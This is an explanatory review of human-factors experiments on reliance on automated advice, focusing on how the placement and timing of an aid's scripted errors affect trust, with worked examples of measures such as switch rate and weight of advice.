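# Trial order, error placement and carryover in experiments on reliance on automated advice

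## How experiments script an aid's errors and measure reliance

An automated aid is a system that gives a person advice on a decision the person still has to make. Examples include collision alarms in vehicles, software that suggests ratings for mammograms, and chatbots that answer physics questions. Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied for decades how people use such advice when some of it is wrong. They define reliance as what a person does with the advice, such as accepting it, shifting their own answer towards it or not checking it, and trust as the attitude the person reports. Overreliance means following the aid when its advice is wrong.

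Real aids make mistakes unpredictably, so many researchers script the aid and decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 7 used a simulated system instead of a real one. Scripting lets researchers control how many mistakes the aid makes, but they must also decide where in the session to put them. Two sessions with the same number of mistakes in different places can leave participants with quite different levels of trust and overreliance.

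### The advice-taking trial

Most of these experiments follow a format that psychologists developed to study advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the judge-advisor framework, in which the participant is the judge who makes the decision and the aid is the advisor.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ran a typical version with 75 participants. Each participant studied a long series of pictures and then completed 40 trials. On every trial, the participant saw two pictures, picked the one that looked familiar and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended the left or the right picture. The participant gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and moved a slider to report their trust in the aid. Because there were only two pictures, participants could infer from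 the feedback whether the aid had been right. The aid gave correct advice on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but didn't know its accuracy.

Some experiments skip the first answer and present the advice together with the case. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 4 of their 22 studies, while 20 used two or more steps (a few used both). The first answer is valuable because it records what the participant thought before the aid could influence them.

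Sessions vary widely in length. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave each participant only five conversations with a chatbot. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) used 110 trials, on which people estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a display. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had participants steer a simulated farm vehicle for an hour, divided into 240 events of 15 seconds. An alarm lit up when the aid detected a deer ahead, and the participant, without giving a first answer, chose whether to look outside before acting on the alarm.

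### Reliability and the error schedule

Reliability is the share of trials on which the aid is correct, over the whole session or some stated part of it. Sanchez's aid made 11 errors in 240 events, so its reliability was 95.4%. The error schedule is the list of trials on which the aid gives wrong advice. A schedule determines the reliability, but different schedules can have the same reliability. For example, there are 120 ways to place three errors in ten trials, and all of them make the aid 70% reliable.

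Sanchez observed that earlier studies did not report when the aid's errors occurred, and drew two such ten-event systems to illustrate the point. The table below shows the two extreme cases, with errors on trials 1 to 3 in one schedule and on trials 8 to 10 in the other. Cumulative reliability is the number of correct pieces of advice so far divided by the number of trials so far.

| Trial | Errors first: advice | Errors first: cumulative reliability | Errors last: advice | Errors last: cumulative reliability |
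|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0% | right | 100% |
| 2 | wrong | 0% | right | 100% |
| 3 | wrong | 0% | right | 100% |
| 4 | right | 25% | right | 100% |
| 5 | right | 40% | right | 100% |
| 6 | right | 50% | right | 100% |
| 7 | right | 57% | right | 100% |
| 8 | right | 63% | wrong | 88% |
| 9 | right | 67% | wrong | 78% |
| 10 | right | 70% | wrong | 70% |

The two columns are equal only on the last trial. Averaged over the session, cumulative reliability is about 37% with the errors first and about 94% with the errors last. A participant who kept a perfect tally would therefore have good reason to treat the two aids differently on every trial before the tenth, but would have to rate them equally reliable at the end. Their recent records would still differ, since over the last five trials the aid is right every time with the errors first and only twice with the errors last.

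For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that the suggested mammogram ratings came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Reliability was thus 76% over the whole session but 70% over the 40 suggestions that supplied the results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Roughly half the sessions ran from easy to hard and the rest from hard to easy, so the same failures came near the start for some participants and near the end for others.

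### Measures of reliance

The crudest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the aid's. It overstates reliance because people often would have given the same answer without the aid. The switch rate excludes those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "switch fraction" and defines it as the number of trials on which the participant changed to the aid's answer, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed. Suppose a participant's first answer differs from the aid's on 4 of 10 trials, and the participant switches on 3 of those 4 and changes nothing else. The switch rate is 3/4, or 75%, while agreement is 90% because it also counts the six answers that matched before the advice appeared.

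Neither number reflects whether the advice was right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates acceptance after initial disagreement separately for correct and incorrect advice. When an experiment recorded no first answers, it estimates acceptance using a control group that worked without the aid. If 60% of the control group disagreed with the aid on a case, but only 30% of the people who saw its advice did, the advice halved disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%.

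When the answer is a quantity, researchers can record how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a participant first estimates that 50% of a display is blue, sees the aid recommend 58% and settles on 54%, the weight of advice is (54 − 50)/(58 − 50) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure is common, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples that used it.

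An average weight can hide how participants used the advice. As Love and colleagues explain, a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. The weight also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 50 and advice of 51, a slip of the mouse to 52 produces a weight of 2. In their data, 26% of weights fell below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy, resetting such values to 0 or 1, created peaks at both ends that were not in the raw responses. This instability complicates comparisons between stretches of good and bad advice, because accurate advice tends to be closer to the participant's own estimate. Weights above 1 made up 14.3% of responses while the aid was accurate and 6.9% while it was not.

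A commission error is an instance of following wrong advice. If the aid is wrong on 3 trials and the participant follows it on 2 of them, the commission error rate is 2/3, or 67%. Researchers need to count wrong-advice trials separately because participants can do well overall by always agreeing with a mostly reliable aid. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, but overrides of wrong advice made up only 9.7 of those percentage points. They therefore followed about 61% of the wrong advice, and roughly 64% of their decisions were appropriate, meaning that they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Accepting all the advice would have raised that figure to 75%, with a commission error rate of 100%.

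Studies differ in what they count as following the advice. Sometimes a participant's first answer already matches the wrong advice, and the participant keeps it. According to Raees and Papangelis, the traditional scoring counts this as overreliance, while a newer scheme excludes the trial because nothing shows that the aid influenced the answer. If a schedule has three errors, a participant's overreliance rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so small differences between schedules are hard to detect without many participants. Dratsch and colleagues used 12 wrong suggestions and measured accuracy on those cases, which fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

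People can check an aid on every trial, whether or not it is wrong, so measuring checking lets researchers see the effect of an error on the very next event. Sanchez's participants had to hold down the spacebar to see outside, and he counted the first press in each 15-second event, up to 240 in a session. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey asked 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. The students could click to open the raw readings before they confirmed a diagnosis. The researchers recorded how long this took and what share of the necessary readings each student opened. But checking does not guarantee a good decision. Of the 11 students who followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 5 had opened all the readings they needed to reject it.

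### Trust ratings

Researchers differ widely in how often they collect trust ratings. Yang and colleagues asked for a rating on a 100-point scale after each of their 40 trials and analysed the change from one rating to the next. Reichenbach and colleagues asked before each half-hour block and at the end. Sanchez asked once, after the session. A single closing rating can't show whether trust fell and recovered or never moved. It also comes minutes after the last errors in one schedule and perhaps half an hour after them in another.

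Participants' ratings of an aid can't replace a measure of their behaviour. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had argued for the wrong answer four times adopted its answer to the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for those whose chatbot had been right four times. But in the survey after the fifth conversation, the first group gave their chatbot a higher rating for how often it was wrong (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

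### Why feedback matters

The participants in that experiment never learned the correct answers, and people cannot learn about an aid from errors they don't notice. To test how much this matters, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback after each conversation or no feedback. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant held with high confidence. With feedback, participants gave way to the previously accurate chatbot 67% of the time and to the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

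Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people judging which of two boxes held more dots could tell better advisors from worse ones even without feedback. They argue that people judge advisors against their own confident answers and trust an advisor less for contradicting them. However, agreement with an advisor understates differences in accuracy. If the participant is right with probability *a* and the advisor, independently, with probability *b*, they agree on a two-choice question with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A participant who is right 70% of the time therefore agrees with a 90% reliable advisor on 66% of trials and with a 70% reliable one on 58%, so a 20-point difference in reliability produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Agreement also misleads when the two make the same mistakes,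 because the participant then takes a shared error as a sign of quality. Jones and colleagues largely prevented this kind of learning by making sure that participants were wrong on half of the first four questions and disagreed with the chatbot on half, which may be why their participants learned so little.

The errors a participant experiences can therefore differ from those in the script. If the aid errs on trials 1 to 3 and a participant notices only the third error, that participant has experienced a 90% reliable aid with one early error. Researchers can also withhold feedback on purpose. Anthis and colleagues let people see the tool's successes and failures in the first phase, then hid all results while measuring how much people would pay to use it, so that new results couldn't change people's opinion of the tool.

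### Primacy, recency and carryover

A primacy effect occurs when early experience weighs more than later experience in a judgement, and a recency effect occurs when the latest experience weighs more. Suppose a participant judges an aid following either schedule in the table by its average record, but counts the first five trials double. The aid with its errors first then scores 9 out of 15, or 60%, and the aid with its errors last scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. Counting the last five trials double instead reverses the two scores. Researchers disagree about which effect is more common, and about whether either needs an explanation beyond ordinary learning.

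Carryover is the effect of an earlier trial, block, condition or session on behaviour in a later one. Love and colleagues gave participants accurate advice, then poor advice, then advice as accurate as at the start. The mean weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and recovered only to 0.46. Practice might explain part of the shortfall, since participants' unaided estimates had improved slightly by the third phase and they needed less help. But their estimates after advice were worse than in the first phase, which suggests that they were now discounting good advice because of the bad advice before it.

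Researchers who script an aid's errors must therefore decide where in the session to place them and whether to cluster them or spread them out. If each participant completes several conditions in turn, researchers must also consider how much experience with one condition distorts the comparison with the next.

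## The view that early errors do lasting damage

Many researchers argue that people form an opinion of an aid from its first few pieces of advice and are slow to revise it. If so, an error near the start of a session should reduce reliance more than the same error near the end, and reliance should stay lower after the aid starts giving correct advice again. Kim, Yang and Zhang, in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), found both effects in two experiments with a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error. The error reduced reliance substantially and persistently when people had only just started using the algorithm. When they had already used it for an extended period, their reliance fell less and then recovered.

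If an early error reduces reliance only briefly, researchers can let a few trials pass before they start measuring, even if the drop is large. If the loss lasts, a single error on trial 2 lowers every later measurement, and an aid that errs early will seem less useful than an equally reliable one that errs later.

### Why an early error might have a lasting effect

The most common explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little as new information arrives. Suppose an aid is right on nine of ten trials, and a participant then judges its reliability by giving 30% of the weight to the first trial and 70% to the average of the other nine. If the error came on trial 1, the participant rates the aid as 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70% reliable. If it came on trial 10, the rating is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 89 = 92%.

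First impressions can also affect which evidence people look for. Nourani, Roy and colleagues, in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), note that anchoring overlaps with confirmation bias, the tendency to collect information that fits an initial assumption and neglect information that might refute it. A participant who has decided that an aid is poor might search its later advice for faults and take little notice when it is right.

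A second explanation, disengagement, doesn't require any bias in how people weigh evidence. As Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* explains, people who do not follow an algorithm's recommendations miss opportunities to observe how accurate it is. For example, a participant might consult an aid only while its observed record is at least 50%, and find out whether the advice was right only after consulting it. An error on trial 1 leaves the record at 0%, so the participant stops and never sees the nine correct answers that would have followed. An error on trial 10, after nine correct answers, leaves the record at 90%, and the participant continues. The early error makes the participant stop using the aid, even though they keep an accurate tally and apply the same rule in both cases.

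People who stop using an aid miss its later successes only if they have to use it to learn how well it performs. In a typical advice-taking trial with feedback, someone who ignores the advice still finds out whether it was right. If an early error has a lasting effect in that kind of experiment, researchers need another explanation, such as anchoring.

When people turn away from an aid, missing information may not be the only reason. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people played rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds with advice from an algorithm. Each player made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed the choice. Afterwards the player saw the result of that decision and what the opposite decision would have produced, so rejecting the advice hid no information. Even so, rejecting advice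 in one round consistently made players more likely to reject it again, while their reaction to having accepted it varied with the outcome. They may have fallen into a habit, or paid less attention to successes they had passed up.

In Gill and colleagues' study, players used the advice less after early errors and more after early successes, as the early-damage view predicts. But the researchers didn't script those errors. Their algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, so a player who got bad advice early may have been facing an opponent who stayed hard to predict, and the later advice may have been worse too. Researchers can avoid this problem by scripting the aid so that everyone gets the same later advice.

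### Equal time to recover

To find out whether early errors do lasting damage, researchers also have to observe people for long enough after late errors. Suppose a session has 20 trials and one error, on either trial 2 or trial 19, and that people react in the same way wherever the error falls: reliance drops by 40 percentage points on the next trial and then recovers by 10 points per trial. The early error lowers reliance by 40, 30, 20 and 10 points on the next four trials, which reduces the session average by 5 points. The late error affects only trial 20 and reduces the average by 2 points. Researchers who compared session averages would therefore conclude that early errors do more harm. If they measured reliance only on trial 20, they would conclude that late errors do more harm, because reliance would have recovered from the early error but would still be 40 points lower after the late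 one.

A fairer comparison uses reliance measured the same number of trials after each error, such as five. It also includes a group that saw no error, because reliance can rise or fall as people get used to the task. If reliance five trials after an early error is 15 points below that group's, but only 3 points below it five trials after a late error, the early error has done more lasting damage.

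Kim, Yang and Zhang could describe the effect of a late error as temporary only because they kept observing people after it, so their result is better evidence of how long the effect lasts than a comparison of session averages or closing trust scores. However, they found that the timing of the error had no significant effect on reliance when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

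One possible reason is disengagement. People who can only accept or reject a prediction may abandon the algorithm after an early mistake, whereas people who can give it partial weight can be cautious while still using it, so they keep seeing how it performs. Anchoring alone doesn't obviously predict this difference, since people with more control have the same bad first experience. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title summarises Kim's research on error timing, also reports that people who could adjust their dependence on the AI were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

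### Evidence that reliance recovers

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, tested early and late errors with 208 participants, who evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Reliance dropped significantly after early errors but not after late ones, which fits the idea that early errors do more damage. But reliance recovered, and trust ratings, which fell significantly after both early and late errors, recovered rapidly in both conditions.

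This experiment is therefore evidence against lasting damage, at least from an occasional error by an aid that otherwise performs well. There were only 14 cases, so participants regained their reliance within at most 13 cases after an error. They received advice throughout, so they had little opportunity to disengage and miss the aid's later performance. That might explain why Kahr and colleagues found that reliance recovered, while Kim, Yang and Zhang found a persistent loss, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

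The evidence that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones is weaker than it appears. A significant drop after early errors and a non-significant drop after late ones do not show that the two drops differ. If reliance fell by 10 points after an early error and by 7 after a late one, the first drop could be statistically significant and the second not, even though the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

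Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), discusses this experiment alongside several others, including a delivery-planning task that people completed in four sessions over two weeks. Kahr concludes that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and stop them from adjusting properly to the AI's performance, but describes the resulting overreliance or underreliance as temporary. People became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, though Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not be appropriate when the aid keeps making mistakes.

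Recent experiments with language models show that people react to early errors, but they reveal little about how long the reaction lasts. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned that their chatbot had been wrong four times, they deferred to it less often in the fifth conversation. That conversation was the last, so the experiment could not show whether they would have come to rely on the chatbot again. Anthis and colleagues confirmed with 577 participants that people who saw a diagram-drawing tool fail more often were less inclined to use it later, but they did not set out to test the timing of the failures.

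### Seeing strengths or weaknesses first

An early run of failures can have benefits too. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of policies, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had 30 cooking videos and an AI search tool for finding actions and objects in them. Four policies involved things that the AI recognised well, and four involved things that it misidentified or missed. Some students started with the policies that suited the AI and others with the ones that didn't, but everyone saw the same policies by the end. The analysis covered 110 students.

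Students who saw the weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the policies than students who saw the strengths first. But when they later estimated the AI's accuracy on individual items, they underestimated it for the items the AI recognised well, compared with the other group, and were less confident in their estimates. The order of the policies accounted for about 6% of the variation in policy errors and a similar share of the variation in the estimates, so the effects were modest.

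The underestimation is good evidence for a primacy effect. The students who underestimated the AI had finished four policies on which it worked well just before answering the questions. If the latest experience had counted most, they should have given the AI more credit than the other group did. The difference in policy errors is harder to interpret. Nourani and colleagues attribute it to overreliance among students who saw the strengths first, partly because those students reported using the AI's explanations more. But they measured wrong answers about policies, and a student could get a policy wrong without having accepted a wrong search result. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because students who started with the strong policies had more experience with the tool when they reached the hard ones, which should have helped them. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

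A good first impression can improve users' estimates of an AI's accuracy on items it handles well, while making them more likely to accept its errors on items it handles badly. Suppose the AI recognises carrots 90% of the time and pineapples 40% of the time. A student who starts with carrots expects the AI to be right about 85% of the time, and a student who starts with pineapples expects 60%. On carrots, the first student's estimate is off by 5 points and the second's by 30. On the pineapple policies, however, the first student is more likely to accept a wrong result without watching the video, while the second checks the video and gets the answer right.

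Nourani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy on poorly recognised items, although this example also suggests that the optimistic student should overestimate its accuracy on pineapples. This might be because students answered the policies as they went along but estimated the AI's accuracy only at the end. By then, those who saw the strengths first could have learned about the weaknesses, too late to correct their earlier answers.

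Half the students also saw explanations of the AI's results, including the video segments it had relied on and its confidence in each item. The explanations did not remove the effect of order on policy errors. They also did not help students predict what the AI would do with a new image. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

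The 2022 article by Nourani and colleagues presents the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. It adds a conceptual model of how users' backgrounds and past experiences affect the way they work with AI. In an earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, a bad first impression left people who knew the subject with significantly lower trust, while novices adjusted their trust to what they observed. People who know a subject can better recognise errors, so an early error might do more damage among experts than among the students and online workers who take part in many of these experiments.

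### A whole session of bad advice

A bad start might matter more if it lasts an entire session and people then have days to think about it. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, asked people to find housing on a website in three sessions spread over a week. Each session had two searches. Each search offered 12 houses, only one of which met all the requirements, and participants could ask an aid to suggest a house. The aid was either right on both searches in a session or wrong on both. The researchers assigned 201 people to the eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions, and measured trust with a questionnaire after each session.

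Among people who had one good session out of three, average trust over the week was significantly higher when the good session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as support for the view that first impressions matter. However, an early success raises the average of the three ratings more than a late one does, even without any primacy effect. A participant who rated the aid by its exact record so far would give it 100%, 50% and 33% if the good session came first, an average of 61%. If the good session came last, the ratings would be 0%, 0% and 33%, an average of 11%.

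The three groups with two good sessions and one bad one provide a harder test of the early-damage view, and their results count against it. A participant who kept an exact record would give an average rating of 89% if the bad session came last and 39% if it came first. Yet Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust among these groups. In the group whose bad session came first, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an initial fault if the system appears to be learning.

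Their data on how often participants asked for help also allow a test of disengagement, because participants saw the aid's suggestion only if they clicked a button. By the start of the third session, each participant had one of four histories. The table combines groups with the same history up to that point. It shows the share of participants who asked for help on the first search of the first session, before they had seen any advice, and on the first search of the third session.

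| Advice in sessions 1 and 2 | Participants | Asked for help at start of session 1 | Asked for help at start of session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then good | 51 | 73% | 75% |
| Bad, then good | 52 | 69% | 65% |
| Good, then bad | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Bad, then bad | 48 | 63% | 48% |

Two bad sessions put many people off asking for help, but one bad session at the start did not do so for long. Among people who had one bad session and one good one, requests for help were then only 4 points below their starting level if the bad session came first, and 12 points below if it came second, so the more recent session seems to have mattered at least as much as the first. These figures are imprecise. The last row combines two identically treated groups of 24 people, yet 33% of one and 63% of the other asked for help at the start of session 3.

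### Early failures by vehicles and robots

The clearest sign that an early failure holds back trust comes from a driving simulator study. Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, told 61 drivers that they would spend 35 minutes in a highly automated car on a motorway. For some drivers, the lane markings disappeared one minute after the start, and the car zigzagged for 350 metres. For the others, this happened near the end. Between these two points, the car dealt correctly with roadworks, a slow truck and a deer crossing the road. Drivers rated their trust on a 100-point scale after each event.

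Drivers who went through the early zigzag trusted the car more when they rated it again six minutes later, but their trust did not grow further as the car handled the later events well. Trust did grow among drivers who had not yet seen a failure. The gap remained on a longer questionnaire at the end of the drive. Average scores, weighted by subgroup size, started at about 60 out of 100 in both groups and rose to 70 when the failure came early and 79 when it came late, even though drivers in the late group had only just experienced the zigzag.

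Nearly all of that difference came from drivers whose car gave accurate warnings throughout. Their final trust was about 68 with an early zigzag and 83 with a late one. The other drivers received four false alerts, and their warning system missed two real events. Their final trust was about 73 with an early zigzag and 75 with a late one. An early failure may therefore matter less when people later see smaller faults, but each of these four groups had only 15 or 16 drivers, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

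In Manchon and colleagues' experiment, drivers had about half an hour and three well-handled events in which to regain their trust after the early zigzag. The only event after the late zigzag was an unexpected demand that the driver take over, which lowered trust further. The experiment therefore provides evidence that an early failure can have a lasting effect, but not that a late failure's effect is brief. For evidence of the latter, Manchon and colleagues cite a different experiment, in which a malfunction halfway through a drive sharply reduced trust, but trust returned to its earlier level within minutes.

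Rossi and colleagues reported a similar effect with robots. Severe errors at the beginning of an interaction affected people's trust more than severe errors at the end. The severity may matter. The algorithm in the experiments by Kim, Yang and Zhang also made a substantial error, and a car that swerves across its lane is hard to overlook. These findings may not apply to a slightly inaccurate estimate on trial 2, which a participant might not notice.

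In the driving experiment, the late zigzag caused at least as large an immediate loss of trust as the early one. Compared with uneventful driving, and after adjusting for differences such as the drivers' initial trust, trust ratings were about 26 points lower just after the late zigzag and 17 points lower just after the early one. Drivers in the late condition had built up more trust by then, so they had more to lose.

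## The view that late errors do the most damage

Other researchers think that people judge an aid mainly by its latest performance. If they are right, an error near the end of a session should reduce trust more than the same error near the start. The main support comes from three experiments, which used a collision alarm, a robot arm and an image classifier. In each, trust was lowest in a group that saw failures at the end.

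### Why a late error might count most

People who study a list usually remember the last items best, then the first, then the ones in the middle. Psychologists call this the serial-position effect. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, predicted that people would remember a robot's successes and failures in the same way. They also discuss the peak-end effect, in which the most intense moment of an experience and its ending dominate people's memory of it. For example, patients rate a colonoscopy as less painful overall when doctors rearrange its painful and painless parts to take advantage of this effect. If people remember aids in this way, a serious mistake at the end should do the most harm, because it is both the worst moment and the last.

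Giving extra weight to recent performance can also be sensible. Suppose an alarm works for 50 trials and then fails three times in a row. It may have developed a fault, so someone deciding whether to rely on it on trial 54 has good reason to give more weight to the last three trials than to the first 50.

A late error can also leave trust lower at the end of a session even if people give it no extra weight, because trust has no time to recover. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that people may forgive an early mistake if the AI then performs reliably, but that a late mistake limits the opportunity for repair. A questionnaire at the end of the session may therefore detect only the damage from a late mistake, even if an early one did just as much.

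A long delay after the late error, without any further advice, would help show which explanation is right. If the error counts heavily only because it is fresh in memory, its effect should fade during the delay. If only correct advice can restore trust, trust should stay low. Giving more correct advice after the error would be less informative, because trust would have time to recover and the error would also no longer be the latest experience.

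### Errors early, late or throughout an hour

Sanchez compared error schedules in his second experiment with the simulated farm vehicle, whose alarm warned of deer. The participants were 60 people aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75. (His first experiment, with 20 young farmers, used only one schedule.) For half the participants, every error but the last was a false alarm, in which the alarm sounded without a deer, and the last was a miss, in which a deer appeared without an alarm. For the other half, the two kinds were reversed. Swerving during a false alarm carried the same penalty as hitting a deer that the alarm had missed, and participants got immediate feedback on both mistakes.

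The errors fell in the first half of the hour, in the second half or throughout. The late schedule was nearly the same as the early one shifted by 30 minutes, so the errors were about equally concentrated in both. After the last error, the alarm worked faultlessly for 31 minutes before the early-error group rated it, compared with about two minutes for the late-error group.

Before running the experiment, Sanchez predicted that late errors would produce the lowest trust, and they did. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the alarm significantly less when its errors came in the second half than when they came in the first half or were spread throughout. The effect was large (F(2,108) = 22.6), and placement accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Sanchez reports 11 errors in every schedule, but his printed list of events shows only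 10 for the late and spread schedules. If the list is right, participants trusted the late-error alarm less even though it made one fewer error than the early-error alarm.

The last error came at the same moment in the spread and late schedules, about two minutes before the rating. Across both experiments, 123 of 140 participants missed this final, unusual error. Yet trust was higher when errors were spread out, so a single error just before the rating can't explain the result. People may instead have judged the alarm on a longer recent period. In the last 15 minutes, it made four errors in the late schedule, two in the spread schedule and none in the early one.

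Participants also estimated the alarm's reliability as a percentage. Older adults gave significantly lower estimates when errors came late. Error placement did not significantly change younger adults' estimates, although it did affect their trust, so asking only for a percentage would have missed that effect. Younger participants may have known roughly how often the alarm had been wrong and still trusted it less when the errors came in the final half hour.

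Sanchez concluded that overall reliability isn't enough to describe an aid, and that researchers should also report how its errors are distributed. Some earlier studies had left this out, including one of his own that compared aids that were 100%, 80% and 60% reliable. Readers of such studies can't tell whether the errors fell near the final questionnaire. Sanchez and colleagues followed the dissertation with a journal article in 2014.

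### The same robot performance in three orders

Luebbers and colleagues kept the robot's performance constant by filming it. In six videos, a robot arm tried to deliver furniture parts to a bin. It delivered all of the parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last. A second saw the reverse order. A third saw the failures in the middle, with one success at the start and one at the end. After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed. They then played a short memory game to separate the videos from the final survey, which asked about the robot as a whole.

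The analysis covered 53 people. The table shows average scores on seven-point scales.

| Position of the failures | Average rating after each video | Competence in final survey | Trust in final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

In the final survey, people who saw the failures last rated the robot about a point lower than the other groups on both competence and trust. These differences were significant, while the differences in the average rating after each video were not. The three groups therefore seem to have judged the individual performances alike and differed only when they rated the robot overall. Luebbers and colleagues found no sign of a primacy effect, since it made almost no difference whether the failures came first or in the middle.

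The ratings after each video don't show how opinions of the robot developed, because each rating covered only the video participants had just watched. Someone who rates a failure 1 and a success 7 will have the same average whatever order the videos come in, even if their opinion of the robot changes a lot along the way. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, since participants watched the robot but never had to decide whether to depend on it.

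The order had a strong effect, but two better performances were enough to remove it. When the failures came in the middle, the robot then had one partial and one full success, and participants remembered it almost exactly as favourably as those who saw the failures first. This fits the idea that people recover quickly from a failure, at least when they are watching videos that have no consequences for them.

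### One wrong image out of fourteen

The experiment by Freel and colleagues was larger, but its evidence on timing is weaker. They asked 364 people to review 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Participants said whether they agreed with each classification and then saw the correct answer. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point in between. The mistake was either severe or mild, as rated beforehand by 117 other people. After the last image, participants completed a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

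| Severity | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Averaged over both levels of severity, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. This gap of 0.10 is tiny on a 1-to-5 scale, and smaller than the 0.14 gap between the two groups in the last column, who saw no error and so should not have differed. Mild errors did slightly less harm at the end than at the start. The only sign that late errors are worse comes from severe ones, which left trust 0.26 points lower when they came last than when they came first.

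Even that difference is uncertain. If the groups were of equal size, each average in the table comes from about 45 people. Given how much individual ratings varied, a gap of 0.26 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Freel and colleagues found a significant overall effect of timing and a significant interaction between timing and severity. But when they left out the participants who saw no error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047) and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.08).

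Further comparisons between individual groups showed significant differences only in the military setting. Each was between participants who saw a severe error last and participants who saw a mild error or none. For example, trust was 0.91 points lower after a severe final error than after a mild final error, which is evidence about severity because the timing was the same. Testing the effect of timing would require comparing a severe final error with a severe first error, and that comparison is not among the significant results.

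There is also no good evidence that timing matters more in a military setting. Freel and colleagues tested whether the combined effect of timing and severity differed between the settings and found no sign that it did (p = 0.58).

Participants' comments support the idea that people can regain confidence in an AI after an early error. One moderator whose AI got the first image wrong wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Some military operators were less forgiving. One noted that the AI had been right on every image after the first, but thought this meant nothing because it could still make substantial mistakes.

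### Ratings at the end of a session

All three experiments rely largely on ratings taken at the end of the session, which favours a recency effect. Between the errors and the ratings, the early-error groups saw 31 faultless minutes from the alarm, four better performances from the robot or 13 correct classifications from the AI, while the late-error groups saw about two faultless minutes or nothing. Luebbers and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues, who asked people to rate their trust while a robot was operating. Trust fell steeply when the robot became less reliable and rose slowly once it worked well again. A questionnaire just after a late error would therefore measure trust near its lowest point, while one long after an early error would measure it once it had mostly recovered.

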